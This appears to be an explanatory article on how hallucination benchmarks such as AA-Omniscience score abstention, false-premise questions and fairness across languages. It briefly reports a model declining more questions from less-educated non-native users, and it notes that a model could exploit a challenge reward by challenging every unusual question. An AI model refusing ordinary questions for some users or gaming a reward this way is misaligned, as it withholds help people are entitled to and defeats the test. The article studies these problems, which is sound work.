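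When the benchmark launched in November 2025, a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth out of 36. The most cautious model actually attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. Jackson and colleagues call the high rank of total abstention a limitation and suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 0.5. That would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third, and a model that answered everything with 50% accuracy would score 25 instead of 0. But the high rank is a defect only if a penalty of 1 overstates the harm from mistakes. Otherwise the rank is fair, because 33 models gave wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

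Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had already published, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Removing easy questions also makes the test harder than ordinary use, so a model that breaks even on it may do much better on the questions people usually ask.

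The company publishes a sample of the questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, so a developer can use the public sample for an inexpensive first test. If a model later does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer may have trained it on them. Both sets use the same published prompt, so this comparison can't show whether a developer trained a model on that prompt.

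### Scores in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis' leaderboard of 5 September 2026, which used the original questions, put GPT-6 Astra first with 44 points and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. The table shows its figures for version 1.1 on 1 November 2026. Figures marked "about" or "at most" are calculated from the others. The hallucination rate is again wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct.

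| | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 70% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 46 | at most 48% | 4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 came second on net score, with 48. Gemini 4 Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, but it had the lowest hallucination rate and could still be the better choice where mistakes are serious. If its accuracy is close to 48%, it overtakes Gemini 4 Carbon when the penalty is above about 4.

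A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model is useful. On the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. A model that size probably knows few of the answers, so it must have declined to answer most of the questions.

The published ranking for the newest models covers accuracy, which doesn't show how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on version 1.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra second. A day later, *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reported developers' complaints that GPT-6.2 hallucinated more than before. These complaints are weak evidence because they were first impressions within hours of the release.

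Companies' own figures can depend heavily on how they run the test. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in early September. On launch day, the company changed the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. The new model has the lower rate in both versions, but its predecessor's rate is about three times as high in the first and almost five times as high in the second.

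### Do leading benchmarks now penalize errors?

Benchmarks reward abstaining a little more than they did in 2025, when nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for it. Artificial Analysis' overall index now combines nine evaluations. One of them, AA-Omniscience, makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations.

Most of the rest of the index scores giving up the same as failing. HLE-Diamond (10% of the weight), a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, collects confidence scores but grades only accuracy. In AA-Briefcase (15%), a test of long office projects, an agent can abandon a task it considers impossible, but the prompt warns against doing so just because the task is difficult. AutomationBench-AA (5%) is a partial exception. An agent that breaks a safety rule gets zero for the whole task, so an agent that has finished part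 of the work can gain by stopping. Outside the index, the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA also gives zero to work that contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

The index's formula can also penalize right answers. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 got about 2,040 questions right and 660 wrong, and gave no full answer to the other 300. If it answered 100 of those 300 correctly and nothing else changed, its accuracy would rise by 3.3 percentage points, adding 0.33 points to the index. But the same 660 mistakes would then be 77% of the questions it didn't get right, up from 69%, which would subtract 0.40 points. The index would therefore fall by about 0.07 points, while the net score would rise by 3.3, so the net score is safer to optimize.

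### When the question is at fault

All these tests use questions that have answers. Someone might instead ask when Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, although she won only two. Pointing out the mistake is much more useful than replying "I don't know".

In 2025, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues published *AbstentionBench*, which tests 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Some questions have false premises or leave out necessary information, and others have outdated, subjective or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt helped, but didn't solve the problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also tests false premises separately from factual knowledge.

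Penalizing wrong answers doesn't teach a model to point out a mistake in a question. If every training question has an answer, the model learns how often its answers to such questions are right, so a question about Curie and the Nobel Prize looks easy even if it contains a mistake. Adding faulty questions to the training data helps, but under the usual three-valued reward, pointing out the mistake earns no more than saying "I don't know", so training doesn't favor the more useful reply.

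Suppose the designer also scores the model for challenging faulty questions. A right answer or a justified challenge earns 1, a wrong answer or a mistaken challenge loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. Let u be the chance that the question is faulty, and suppose the model would answer a sound version correctly 90% of the time. The expected score is 0.8 − 1.8u for answering and 2u − 1 for challenging the question. The model should answer when u is below 0.44, challenge the question when u is above 0.5, and say "I don't know" in between.

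Without the reward for challenges, raising the penalty for wrong answers from 1 to 3 only lowers the value of u above which the model abstains, from 0.44 to 0.17. The model then abstains more often on sound questions and still doesn't learn to explain what is wrong with the faulty ones.

A model could exploit the new reward by challenging everything that looks unusual. The test should therefore pair each faulty question with a sound one that looks almost the same, such as one about Curie's second Nobel Prize, and report how often the model challenges each kind. Abstain-R1, which gave extra reward for correctly saying what was missing, did part of this by also measuring abstention on answerable questions.

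### Languages, topics and users

An average can hide the fact that a model abstains well for some people and badly for others. Similarly, when exams penalize wrong answers, men and women of equal knowledge don't abstain equally well. In models, the differences come from gaps in knowledge and from confidence that is less accurate for some groups.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. Letting a classifier abstain when unsure raised average accuracy but often widened the accuracy gaps between groups, and more abstention sometimes lowered a group's accuracy. In one dataset of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so a classifier that learns this pattern can be confidently wrong about blond men. Raising the confidence threshold then removes its less confident correct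 answers about them and leaves its confident mistakes. When the researchers trained classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing abstention methods performed up to 20.5% worse in low-resource languages, which have little training text, than in well-resourced ones. Having the model criticise its answer in related languages improved results in the low-resource languages by up to 9.2%.

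How often a model declines to answer can depend on the user's background, even when the questions are identical. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this in 2024 by adding short descriptions of the user to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus declined about 11% of questions from users described as less educated non-native speakers of English, compared with under 4% when there was no description. That model is now old, but the test is easy to repeat.

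The main public benchmarks provide little evidence about whether a model guesses more in some languages than in others. AA-Omniscience is only in English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. Artificial Analysis has a separate index for 16 languages, but it uses four-option questions and counts only right answers, so it can't show whether a model guesses more in Yoruba than in German.

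AA-Omniscience breaks scores down by topic. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. But the benchmark has only about 71 questions per topic (3,000 questions over 42 topics), so for a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's overall results, chance alone could move a topic's score by about 14 points either way.

### Equal thresholds or equal coverage

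Suppose a model is asked 100 questions in each of two languages. In the first, it has a 90% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 20% chance on the other 40. In the second, it has a 90% chance on 20, a 60% chance on 40 and a 20% chance on 40. A wrong answer loses 3 points, so the best confidence threshold for answering is 0.75. The table compares three rules.

| | First language: right / wrong | Score | Second language: right / wrong | Score |
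|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold, 0.75 | 54 / 6 | 36 | 18 / 2 | 12 |
| Same coverage, 60 answers each | 54 / 6 | 36 | 42 / 18 | −12 |
| Same coverage, 20 answers each | 18 / 2 | 12 | 18 / 2 | 12 |

With the same threshold, speakers of the second language get a third as many answers, but the answers are just as reliable. Answering equally often in both languages would either give them three times as many wrong answers or withhold 40 good answers from speakers of the first language without helping anyone. So the same threshold is the better rule if mistakes and abstentions do the same harm in both languages. The remaining gap exists because the model can answer fewer questions reliably in the second language, and only better training or a better fallback can close it.

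This depends on the model being equally well calibrated in both languages. Suppose it is overconfident in the second and states 0.9 confidence on questions it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. All 60 answers then pass a threshold of 0.75, and speakers of that language get 18 wrong answers under a rule that appears to treat both languages equally. Calibrating each language separately fixes this but requires marking answers in each one. With 300 marked answers, a developer can measure an accuracy of 75% to within about 5 percentage points.

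Different thresholds make sense when the harm from abstaining differs. In the earlier example, abstaining did harm of 0.5 and the threshold was 0.70. If speakers of the second language have few other sources, abstaining might do harm of 1.5. The threshold would then fall to 0.50, and the 40 answers with a 60% chance of being right would be worth giving.
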